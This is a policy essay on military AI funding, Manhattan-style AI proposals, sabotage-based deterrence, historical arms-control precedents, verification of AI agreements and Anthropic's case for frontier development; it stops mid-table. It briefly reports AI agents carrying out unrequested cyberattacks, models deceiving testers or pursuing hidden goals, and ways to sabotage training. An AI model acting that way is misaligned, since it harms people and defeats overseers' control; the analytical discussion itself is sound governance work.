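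The 2027 defense budget request is weaker evidence of a return to Cold War leadership than it first appears. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) puts the request for research, development and testing at $343.7 billion, well over twice the 2025 total. But the Pentagon's breakdown shows that about $108 billion of this was to come from a separate budget bill. More than $40 billion of that portion would go to critical minerals and other industrial supplies, which the budget classifies as research.

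The separate bill may never pass, as Novelly (2026) reported in June in *‘A terrible risk’* that senators in charge of spending doubted its prospects. The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027* describes a bill that moves nearly $69 billion, about a fifth of the $350 billion request, into the regular budget. Even if Congress approved all the AI money, the Pentagon would be buying chips and designs that companies had developed for commercial data centres.

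Ruttan was right that defence would lose its lead, but he did not foresee private firms rich enough to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a new technology, or investors willing to fund years of losses. He was more accurate in arguing that companies innovate most when they can build on public research, since AI companies had more than fifty years of it to draw on.

### Defence money in university research

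Universities still depend on the Pentagon to fund much of their AI research. Carnegie Mellon gets 42 percent of its research funding from the Pentagon, according to Widder and colleagues. To see what the military wanted from academics, they collected 7,187 documents inviting grant applications between 2007 and 2023. They used software to search the documents, sort them by topic and match calls that agencies reissued from year to year, then read selected calls closely.

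Widder and his co-authors found that calls for "basic" research often had military purposes. A 2024 fellowship offered money for ambitious research without specific applications in mind, but also required it to relate to long-term national security needs. Another call, for historically Black colleges, suggested that research on laser sensing could help aim artillery. They argue that the label "basic" lets academics avoid moral questions about weapons, while the promise of money draws them towards military problems.

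Academic research also influences military research. New techniques tended to appear in the calls shortly after they became popular among academics. As late as 2018, one call cited the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, and several calls forbade applicants to use it. From about 2020, the calls began to treat AI as inevitable while still listing serious flaws. In this part of its research programme, at least, the Pentagon was following academic research. It was less hesitant elsewhere, since Maven was already using deep learning in 2017.

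The study has limits that its authors mostly acknowledge. They did not try to measure how common each theme was, and a funding call shows what an agency hoped to fund rather than what researchers did with the money. They also openly criticize American military power. Their examples are good evidence that "basic" research can have a military purpose, but don't show how often such grants lead to weapons.

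A dispute in early 2026 raised the same problem for AI safety. AE Studio, a software company, used an online forum to invite applications to a DARPA-funded project from researchers in *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend. Six researchers would each get a team of engineers for two weeks to test a risky idea. Each would contribute about four hours of their time and receive a $1,000 stipend. The most promising idea might get another three months.

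One forum member objected that armed forces are the worst possible misusers of AI, because they design it to be dangerous. The member argued that aligning a system with a military's goals makes it better at causing harm, and wanted AI to have firm moral principles of its own, such as a commitment to peace and lawful behaviour.

A supporter replied that the project was basic research, like the work the National Science Foundation funds. The supporter argued that the Pentagon would build AI with or without alignment researchers, so their refusal to help would only leave it with less reliable systems. The armed forces also have a strong incentive to solve the alignment problem, the supporter said, because they can't safely deploy a system that pursues hidden goals. The supporter described the idea of giving AI a commitment to peace as a wish rather than a technical proposal.

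The appeal to basic research is weak, given what Widder and colleagues found in other funding calls. The claim that refusal changes little has better support. After Google left Project Maven, other contractors continued the work, and the project is now a major programme for Palantir. One researcher's refusal would matter even less, though if most of the field refused, the Pentagon could be left short of expertise.

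Reliability and misuse are also separate problems. Better alignment could prevent a software fault from sending a drone to the wrong target, but it would not stop a commander from choosing an unlawful one. The project is easier to defend if its results also make civilian AI safer, which depends partly on whether they are published. One forum member asked who would own the code and data, and what hurdles researchers would face before publishing. These terms matter because the civilian benefits of Cold War research also depended on ownership and publication.

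### Proposals for a state-led project

Some American officials want the government to lead AI development. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people at every mental task. It recommended long-term contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted orders for AI supplies to have the highest priority under defence purchasing rules, so that suppliers would have to fill them first.

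President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to speed up science with help from companies. It also invites comparison with the Manhattan Project, but its stated aim was much narrower, and as launched it did not set out to build superintelligence. The order told the Energy Department to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data and use them to train AI for research in fields such as fusion, materials and biotechnology. The following month the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

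The best-known objection to a Manhattan-style project comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, a company with Pentagon contracts. They imagine the government gathering chips and top researchers in a desert compound to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Their argument goes roughly like this:

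1. If the project succeeded, the United States could dominate China. If it lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger.
2. China would therefore see the project as a threat to its survival whether it succeeded or failed.
3. China could discover the project, since satellites can see a large compound and many of the best AI researchers are Chinese nationals.
4. Sabotage would be fairly easy. China could recruit insiders, corrupt the training process, attack the cooling or power supply, or, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centre.
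5. China would therefore probably try to stop the project, and the dispute could escalate towards war.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose relying on this threat of sabotage to deter every country from seeking dominance, much as the threat of retaliation deterred nuclear attacks. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They also want governments to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and make more chips at home.

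The danger that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe is real, but it applies to companies as well as governments. A company close to building superintelligence would alarm China for the same reasons, and its data centres are just as visible. They write that several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" are already under way. The desert compound is their own addition to the commission's recommendation, which could amount to a much larger version of the contracts the Pentagon already signs. An open attempt to gain a monopoly would provoke China most, whoever owns the computers.

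Deterrence by sabotage also has problems. A rival would need to know how close a project was to success, which is harder to judge from satellite photographs than the number of missiles in a field. Attacks that only delayed the work might also persuade the other side to hide its next attempt. These problems weaken the case for relying on sabotage to keep the peace, but they don't make a race for dominance safer, since misjudging a rival's progress can itself start a conflict.

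### What carries over from the Cold War

The most applicable lesson from the military's record is the value of long-term public funding. AI needed decades of support before companies could make money from it, and the next fundamental technology may need the same. The Pentagon now looks less likely to provide that support. For 2026 it proposed cutting its basic research funding by 16 percent, to about $2.1 billion, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. Civilian agencies could also provide long-term funding, and their research has higher estimated returns than military research.

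The military's role as first customer mostly does not extend to AI. Its early orders for integrated circuits gave manufacturers the experience to make them cheaply, but AI companies already gain that experience from commercial customers. The Pentagon can't count on commercial developers to follow its lead, just as it couldn't with its programming language Ada in the 1980s. It may still have real influence over products with few civilian buyers, such as software for controlling swarms of armed drones.

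Knowledge also spreads differently now. During the Cold War, civilians often had to wait for the armed forces to release a technology, but the public could use chatbots before most soldiers could. Secrecy now comes largely from AI companies, which publish less than they once did about how they build their best models. Signing with four of these companies protects the Pentagon if any one of them fails, as second sourcing did for chips, but unlike second sourcing, it doesn't make the companies share their designs.

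The Manhattan Project is a poor guide to a state-led AI effort. In 1942 no company was building an atomic bomb, and after the war the US government owned all the reactor fuel and kept the technology secret. Today private companies own the leading models and most of the chips, and they employ many of the best researchers. To lead, a government would have to hire those researchers away, pay the companies to work for it, or take the companies over.

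## Do the first developers of a dangerous technology set its rules?

The case for trusted actors assumes that whoever leads in a technology will shape its norms, including norms of restraint. Leaders in nuclear weapons, biological weapons, genetic engineering and military AI have all proposed limits on themselves and their rivals, with very different results.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. That March a committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, proposed international control of the technology. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, wrote most of the committee's report. The report called for an Atomic Development Authority that would own every uranium and thorium mine in the world, oversee research and production, and license countries to use nuclear energy peacefully.

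As Summerscales (2026) explains in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, the plan relied on controlling uranium rather than secrets. Knowledge would spread, but nobody could build a bomb without uranium, which experts then thought was rare. The authority would also do its own advanced research, because inspectors who fell behind the technology might not recognise a new threat.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an adviser to several presidents, to negotiate at the United Nations. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Baruch's main change was to add penalties for countries that broke the rules and to bar members of the Security Council from vetoing those penalties. Under his plan, the United States would start destroying its bombs only after the system was in place. Five days after Baruch's speech in June, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed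 that countries ban nuclear weapons first and discuss how to check on one another afterwards.

The order mattered because whoever moved first took most of the risk. If the United States disarmed first, the Soviet Union could build a bomb in secret. If the Soviet Union let inspectors in first, it would lose its chance to build a bomb while the Americans still had theirs. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the proposals from going further.

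The American offer was partly to blame. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of what scholars have learned from the comparison, cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues that concludes the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Boudreaux argues that rivals will not consider a proposal fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. Oppenheimer came to a similar view and called the plan a negotiating position rather than a basis for agreement.

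But a more generous offer might have failed too. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents from Stalin's files showing that he approved a Soviet proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946. The Americans had criticised the Soviet position for omitting any controls, and in the Wilson Center's view, he mainly wanted to deny the United States a political advantage. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. The episode is good evidence that even a country with a monopoly can't dictate the rules, but it doesn't show what such a country would have achieved if it had been willing to disarm first.

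### The test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union reached their first nuclear agreement in 1963, fourteen years after the first Soviet test. The United States still had many more warheads, but each country could now offer to stop doing something the other disliked.

The first three nuclear powers had already tried informal restraint. In March 1958 the Soviet Union said it would stop testing if nobody else tested. The United States and Britain agreed to suspend their tests from the end of October, and none of the three carried out a full-scale test for nearly three years. France, which had not joined the suspension, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, the United States followed within weeks, and in 1962 the four nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests. Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban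 Treaty Turns 40* attributes the failure to reach a lasting agreement in these years largely to a dispute over inspections. The Americans feared cheating, and the Soviets feared that inspectors would spy.

In June 1963 President Kennedy pledged that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. On 2 July the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew an earlier offer to allow a few inspections but accepted a ban that left out underground tests. Negotiators in Moscow finished the treaty in ten days. It banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspections on each other's territory, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. An open-air explosion releases radioactive debris that other countries can detect from far away, whereas an underground explosion can look like a small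 earthquake.

Kennedy's pledge may have helped, but both governments had other reasons to agree. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened them, and people around the world were angry about fallout. The treaty also did little to limit the American military, which supported it because Kennedy had promised an aggressive programme of underground tests. France continued to test above ground until 1974 and China until 1980, but no country has done so since. Kimball and Boese credit the treaty with establishing a global norm against atmospheric tests. They add that the treaty reduced public pressure for a complete ban by ending the most visible part of the arms race.

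The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union drafted together, is a better example of leaders setting rules for others. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. The five that had already tested them (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep them for the time being but promised to pursue disarmament. The treaty also promotes peaceful nuclear energy and uses the international safeguards that grew out of Atoms for Peace to check that nuclear material isn't diverted to weapons.

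The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty now has 191 members. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Most other countries had their own reasons to comply. A country that gave up the bomb gained some assurance that its neighbours would too, and allies such as Japan and West Germany also had American protection.

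The unequal bargain has strained the treaty. Its May 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without agreement, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the nuclear powers that they were wrong to expect others to keep their promises if they did not pursue disarmament themselves. The immediate cause of the failure, according to diplomats who spoke to Arms Control Today for *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), was that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran, which Iran refused to accept. The treaty's obligations still remain in force.

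### The norm against using nuclear weapons

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005) that this norm of non-use developed partly against American wishes. If the United States had set the norm, it would be the strongest historical support for the claim that countries that lead in a technology shape how it is used.

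In the 1950s many American leaders expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary weapons. Admiral Arthur Radford, the country's top military officer, predicted in 1956 that the world would accept their use as soon as other countries could obtain them. The Eisenhower administration promoted their selective use, and American diplomats repeatedly opposed UN resolutions calling for a ban. The government wanted to keep the option of using nuclear weapons because its defence plans depended on them.

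The pressure for a ban came mainly from countries without the bomb and from ordinary people. In 1949 citizens of Hiroshima broke American occupation rules to hold the first rally to openly demand abolition. The next year, by Tannenwald's account, a petition to ban the bomb gathered 500 million signatures worldwide. A communist-led organisation had started it, and the Soviet Union hoped to discredit a weapon in which the Americans were ahead, but a ban also appealed to many people who had no interest in helping Moscow.

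American officials contributed to the norm against using nuclear weapons, sometimes without meaning to. Truman halted further atomic bombing the day after the attack on Nagasaki, telling his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. He later refused to give the armed forces custody of the bombs. Vannevar Bush, who had run wartime research, drafted the phrase that led the UN to define "weapons of mass destruction" as a separate category in 1948. Tannenwald thinks this category made nuclear weapons easier to stigmatise. Each year without nuclear war, whatever the reason, also set a precedent for not using them.

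Tannenwald argues that fear of retaliation doesn't explain all of this, because the norm had begun to emerge before the superpowers reached a stalemate in the 1960s. *Atomic Aversion*, a survey experiment on American attitudes, is a more serious challenge. It found that the public had only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons and judged their use largely by whether it would be militarily effective. Presidents may feel more constrained than survey respondents, but Tannenwald counts public opinion among her evidence, so the result weakens her case. It doesn't support the claim that leaders set norms, however. If the norm is real, other people did much to create it, and if countries were merely being prudent, there was no norm for the United States to set.

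### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 the United States announced that it was ending its offensive biological weapons programme. It destroyed its stocks over the next few years and invited journalists to watch. It could give up an entire class of weapon because it still had nuclear weapons.

Britain proposed a worldwide treaty against biological weapons that would also have banned research and provided for inspections. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Milton Leitenberg's 2014 testimony to Congress, reports that the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text. Countries signed the treaty in April 1972. At the end of 1971, the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own biological weapons programme, which eventually included 40 to 50 facilities. Its reserve factories could have produced thousands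 of tons of biological agents within a year of receiving the order.

In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) lists distrust as an important reason the American example had so little effect. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister led a visit to former American weapons laboratories that were becoming a cancer research centre. The conversion had hardly begun, so the visitors saw the building much as the army had left it, and the minister complained that the visit was superficial.

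The United States had also undermined its own message. Until mid-1971 the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell the Soviets that a secret American programme was continuing, in order to mislead Soviet scientists. The National Security Council learned of the operation only in early 1971. Leitenberg concludes from interviews with former Soviet officials that the deception did not affect Moscow's decision. He may be right, but the Soviet documents he has seen date from 1986 or later, so they can't settle the question.

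Soviet scientists had their own reasons to want the programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who advised the Politburo, knew that Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West. Zilinskas thinks Ovchinnikov probably persuaded officials by arguing that the American military would use genetic engineering to make new weapons. He reportedly said that the Communist Party would not pay for ten drugs but would fully support one weapon. The renunciation could do little about these motives, since the research that worried Moscow continued in civilian laboratories.

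The treaty also gave other countries no good way to detect cheating. When anthrax killed more than sixty people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory, but the Soviet government blamed tainted meat. Firm evidence came ten years later, when the director of a weapons laboratory defected to Britain. American and British leaders then asked the Soviet government to end the programme as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev, who knew about it, denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, but talks on access to Russia's military laboratories had collapsed by 1996.

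The norm did spread, at least in public. Nearly every country has joined the convention, and no government openly says it has biological weapons. But Iraq and South Africa also ran secret programmes after signing, so public acceptance of the rule was a poor guide to what governments did.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists in California learned how to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium related to those in the human gut. Other scientists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make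 toxins, and the other would combine bacterial DNA with DNA from animal viruses.

About 140 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions that depended on the estimated danger. Low-risk experiments could take place in an ordinary laboratory. Riskier ones would require sealed cabinets or special air systems, and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The participants also agreed that some experiments were too dangerous to do for the time being.

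As far as anyone knows, every laboratory observed the pause. It was short, only a few groups could do the experiments, and the scientists who asked for it were giving up their own work. Scientists also had a personal interest in safety, since they and their students would probably be infected first. Many hoped that regulating themselves would keep legislators from doing it.

Self-restraint alone might not have lasted once commercial competition began. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the Asilomar recommendations into guidelines that laboratories had to follow to receive its grants. The next year, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to copy the insulin gene, was found to have used a piece of bacterial DNA that the institutes had not yet certified. Companies did not need federal grants, so the guidelines did not bind them, though most said they would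 comply. The institutes relaxed the rules from the late 1970s as experience suggested the risks were smaller than scientists had feared.

Asilomar succeeded partly because its scope was narrow. The organisers limited the discussion to laboratory accidents and left out biological weapons, even though Soviet scientists attended and their government was already building a programme based on the same techniques. The meeting produced a safety norm that was widely accepted among people who wanted to avoid accidents, but it did nothing to restrain a government seeking dangerous microbes.

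### Military AI

The United States was early to publish rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. A Pentagon directive from 2012, revised in January 2023, requires these weapons to be designed so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review certain weapons before the military develops them and again before it uses them. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack, so the Pentagon gave up very little by adopting it.

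In February 2023 the US government proposed similar principles to other countries in a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy. The principles include legal review, careful testing and the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version countries endorsed that November omitted this. The declaration is not legally binding, and more than fifty governments have supported it, though China and Russia have not.

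The Netherlands and South Korea have run a separate series of summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from a Singaporean research institute, compares the three held so far:

| Summit | Countries endorsing the outcome | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
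| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 40 by late February, later 45 | No | No |

The 2026 figure comes from the list of signatories in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). The list includes Britain, France, Pakistan, Turkey and Ukraine, so some countries with nuclear weapons or experience of drone warfare did sign. But 85 countries had attended. Delegates said tension between the United States and Europe made some governments reluctant to sign joint agreements, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). RSIS adds that the declaration left out an expert commission's proposal for a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons.

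The United States therefore persuaded many countries to accept general principles, but not its main rivals, and it then declined to support a later text itself. Its absence in 2026 makes the American commitment look more dependent on who is in office, even though the 2023 declaration isn't cancelled, and this gives other governments less reason to accept limits in return.

Even countries that signed have no agreed way to check on one another. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that some armed drones can switch between waiting for human approval and acting on their own. An inspector examining such a drone on the ground could not tell which mode its operators would use in battle.

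Governments also disagree about what they are trying to regulate. Critics say the American definition of an autonomous weapon is so broad that it could include naval mines. Another influential definition covers only systems that expand their abilities beyond human expectations without human involvement, which excludes almost everything now in use. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would instead apply extra oversight to any system that needs modern AI to work and in which the AI helps to decide on or carry out the use of lethal force. This standard is clearer than "full autonomy", and it would cover planning software as well as drones. It would also cover many systems that armed forces already use in combat and are unlikely to give up.

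### When did a leader's norm spread?

The table compares the cases, treating the nuclear agreements separately because their results differed so much.

| Rule sought | Who led | What the leader gave up | Who complied | How others could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International control of atomic energy, 1946 | United States, with a monopoly | Nothing until controls were working | Nobody; the plan failed | International ownership and inspection |
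| No nuclear tests above ground, 1963 | United States, Soviet Union and Britain | Open-air tests, but not underground ones | All the main testing states after 1980 | Detecting fallout from a distance |
| No new nuclear states, 1968 | United States and Soviet Union | A promise to pursue disarmament | Most countries | International safeguards |
| No use of nuclear weapons | Protest movements and non-nuclear states, often against US policy | Freedom to use the bomb | Every nuclear state since 1945 | A nuclear attack is obvious |
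| No biological weapons, 1972 | United States and Britain | The whole US offensive programme | Most countries, but not the Soviet Union | No inspections |
| Safe recombinant DNA research, 1974–1976 | American biologists | Some of their own experiments, for a time | Nearly all laboratories | Grant conditions and colleagues |
| Responsible military AI, since 2023 | United States, then middle powers | Very little | Unclear | No agreed method |

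Visible self-restraint helped the biologists and may have helped Kennedy, but it failed with biological weapons, where the United States gave up the most. The Soviet government could not easily tell whether the Americans had really given up the weapons, and had reasons to want them even if the Americans had. Restraint by a leader seems to work best when others can easily confirm it and want to do the same.

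Verification strongly influenced which rules governments would accept. The 1963 negotiators reached agreement by dropping the part they could not check from a distance. The 1972 negotiators dropped inspections but kept the broad ban, and the Soviet Union broke it for at least fifteen years. A limited rule that others can check may therefore restrain more behaviour than an ambitious one they can't.

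It also helps if few parties can break the rule. Three governments could agree on the test ban, and a few dozen laboratories could pause their research. But having few parties isn't enough. In 1946 the United States had only one serious rival to persuade, the Soviet Union, which wanted a bomb more than it wanted a rule. In the successful cases, the other parties had their own reasons to comply, such as fear of fallout, a neighbour's bomb or an infection in the laboratory.

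These cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, and several conditions usually appeared together. They still suggest that leadership plays a more limited role than the argument for trusted actors requires. A leader can offer its own restraint in exchange for restraint by others. The United States could offer to stop testing because it had bombs to test, and Berg's letter was influential because its signers could have done the experiments themselves. But they persuaded others only when they gave up some of what their lead allowed them to do, so a developer that can't risk losing its lead can't make much use of this influence.

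### Could other countries check an AI agreement?

Nuclear inspectors can count material. They take the amount of plutonium a plant had at the start of a period, add what arrived, and subtract what left and what remains:

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

Measurements are never perfect, but a large positive result gives inspectors reason to look for plutonium that someone may have diverted. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount a country would need for one bomb.

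This method does not work for AI models, because a thief could copy a model and leave the owner's stock unchanged. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Once a developer has published the weights, it can't recall them. Running a copy takes far fewer computers than training the original, so an agreement to limit who *has* a dangerous model would be very difficult to check.

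An agreement to limit who *trains* a leading model looks more practical. Training one takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and large supplies of electricity and cooling. Satellites can photograph the buildings, and power companies know how much electricity they use. A few companies make the most advanced chips, so governments could also keep records of who buys them. Chips could then have the role that Oppenheimer gave uranium, the scarce ingredient without which knowledge is of little use. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports that Emery-Xu and colleagues revived the idea of international control in 2024. For AI, the closest equivalent of the Atomic Development Authority would be an international body that owned or ran the largest data centres.

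Summerscales notes that by the 1950s, new discoveries of uranium had made it unworkable to control the mines. Chips may similarly become less of a bottleneck if more countries learn to make them, or if better training methods let developers build the same model with fewer. A limit based on the number of chips would then need regular revision, and governments could disagree over each change.

Seeing a data centre also reveals little about what its owner is doing there. The same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way for inspectors to check. Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they were working on, and the developer would keep a log of its training. Inspectors could later repeat small parts of the training to see whether the log matched the fingerprints. They would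 still need to know where most of the chips were, because a developer could do forbidden work on undeclared chips.

Inspectors could also learn company or government secrets. Khrushchev refused even one inspection because he thought it would help the Americans spy, and a visitor to a data centre might be able to steal a model worth billions of dollars. Satellites and other remote sensors eventually eased this problem for nuclear weapons by letting each side watch the other from a distance. AI needs a comparable way to check the work inside a data centre, such as a method that confirms the size of a training run without exposing the model.

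A sensible approach in the meantime is to follow the test ban and start with what outsiders can see. Governments could require developers to declare very large training sites, or limit the size of those sites, more easily than they could ban particular military uses of a model. Such a rule would not cover smaller projects, much as the test ban did not cover underground explosions. It might still be worth having, because only a handful of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, can train the most capable models. The American and Chinese governments also share an interest in preventing accidents and keeping dangerous models away from terrorists, even if neither wants to give up a military advantage.

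Self-restraint by a single developer is harder to demonstrate. If a company announced that it had paused training, its data centre could still be using electricity to serve customers, so a rival would have trouble verifying the pause. The Soviet health minister had the same trouble in 1972, when he toured a laboratory that still looked much as the army had left it.

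## What is the argument for having responsible developers build advanced AI first?

The fullest version of this argument comes from Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. Its founders feared that advanced AI could be disastrous and started a company to build it anyway. Anthropic explained why in its 2023 *Core Views on AI Safety*, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended and revised the reasoning in several essays in 2026. The case combines four claims:

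1. Others will build advanced AI whether or not a careful company does.
2. Safety researchers need to work with the most capable models.
3. A developer with a lead can spend some of it on safety.
4. A careful company can improve its rivals' conduct and the law.

### Would others build it anyway?

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei writes that the formula for powerful AI is so simple that if one company doesn't build it, others will "nearly as fast". If every company in democratic countries stopped, he expects authoritarian countries would keep going, because AI is worth so much to them and nobody could enforce a ban.

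The argument depends heavily on the assumption that rivals would build advanced AI nearly as soon without the careful company. If they would need six months longer, the company's presence gives everyone six months less to prepare. Anthropic acknowledged this danger in 2023, writing that safety research must not speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. Several of its founders had helped show that AI models improve predictably with size, and had led the training of GPT-3, an early large language model. When the *Core Views* appeared on an online forum, one reader asked why Anthropic was offering Claude to the public, since that seemed likely only to intensify the race.

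Amodei's view of slowing down changed during 2026. In January he called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he was urging companies to slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on limits with their governments' help, and that those governments then try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. He still rejects a complete stop, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026).

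If companies can agree to slow down together, the replacement argument may still explain why one developer doesn't quit, but it gives that developer no reason to oppose a rule that binds everyone.

### Research access, time and influence

Anthropic's argument for access to leading models starts from the view that safety research is mostly experimental. Researchers can't observe how a model deceives its testers until they have a model that can deceive them, and large models differ from small ones in ways that are hard to predict. Amodei now says that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because studying the dangers with the models of that time was like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

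But researchers can study a model without working for the company that built it. Amodei's own September plan would have every leading developer give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. If companies agreed to this, or governments required it, much of the research could go ahead without another competitor. Anthropic could reply that nobody was offering such access in 2023, when it made its claim about access. That claim was therefore stronger then than it is now. Anthropic also argued in 2023 that an organisation needs practice at putting safety research into real products, which an outside evaluator can't do for it.

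One argument is that a lead gives developers time to be careful. In January, Amodei proposed restricting exports of chips and chip-making equipment so that autocracies fall a few years behind. Democratic countries could then use this lead to build AI more carefully. In September he estimated that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for safety work.

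A lead improves safety only if the leader gives some of it up. A company that is six months ahead can wait at most six months before its rivals catch up, and it loses sales in the meantime. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race, is preparing to sell shares to the public, and advertises a potential market of $30 trillion. This shows how much a delay could cost the company, though it doesn't show that Amodei is insincere.

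Amodei calls the influence claim a "race to the top". He means that other companies can copy published safety techniques, and that good practices attract employees whom rivals also want. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few recruits have done this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He stresses that he does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

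A leading developer may also be able to persuade lawmakers that AI can be dangerous. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argues that policymakers long saw AI as just another consumer technology, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model changed their view by showing how dangerous AI could be for cybersecurity. The drawback is that Anthropic produced this evidence by building a dangerous model.

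Amodei admits that these aims conflict. A company has more influence when it leads, but leading "also accelerates the field". In a footnote he adds that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in front. This weakens the case for being first, because a developer in second or third place might keep much of the influence while accelerating the field less.

### The argument for democracies

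Amodei also argues that democracies should lead in AI, regardless of which company is ahead. He thinks AI could become the main source of military and economic power, and that a country three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He also fears that AI could make dictatorships permanent. He wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips and chip-making equipment among its members and denies them to adversaries. Other countries could join if they met its standards.

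In an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, he also argued that if the democracies are not ahead, they will be in a close race, which makes it harder to guard against the dangers of their own AI. He added that his attempt to combine a lead with caution "may be futile".

The critical essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues that authoritarian rule is an internal matter, and that we should judge a government's threat to other countries by whether it is aggressive. This is a fair correction, because democracies have started wars and some dictatorships leave their neighbours alone. But a government's past conduct may be a poor guide to what it would do with an overwhelming advantage, since it may have held back only because others could resist. The same worry applies to democracies, and Amodei himself doubts that anyone can safely entrust AI entirely to governments or companies.

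The argument that democracies should lead in AI also doesn't favour any particular company. A careless American developer would keep the United States ahead of China just as well as a careful one, and export controls can widen the lead without any new developer. Anthropic therefore needs its other claims to justify its existence.

### A simple test

Amodei writes that Anthropic's founders expected the company to make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist. This standard can be written as an inequality. Leaving influence aside for the moment, entering the race helps if

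added chance that a careful developer leads × risk avoided when it does > risk added by a faster race

The following numbers are invented to show how the test works. Suppose AI carries a 10 percent risk of disaster if a careful developer leads and a 20 percent risk if a careless one does. Suppose also that the new company raises the chance that a careful developer leads from 20 percent to 50 percent.

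| Situation | Calculation | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| The company stays out | 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 20% | 18% |
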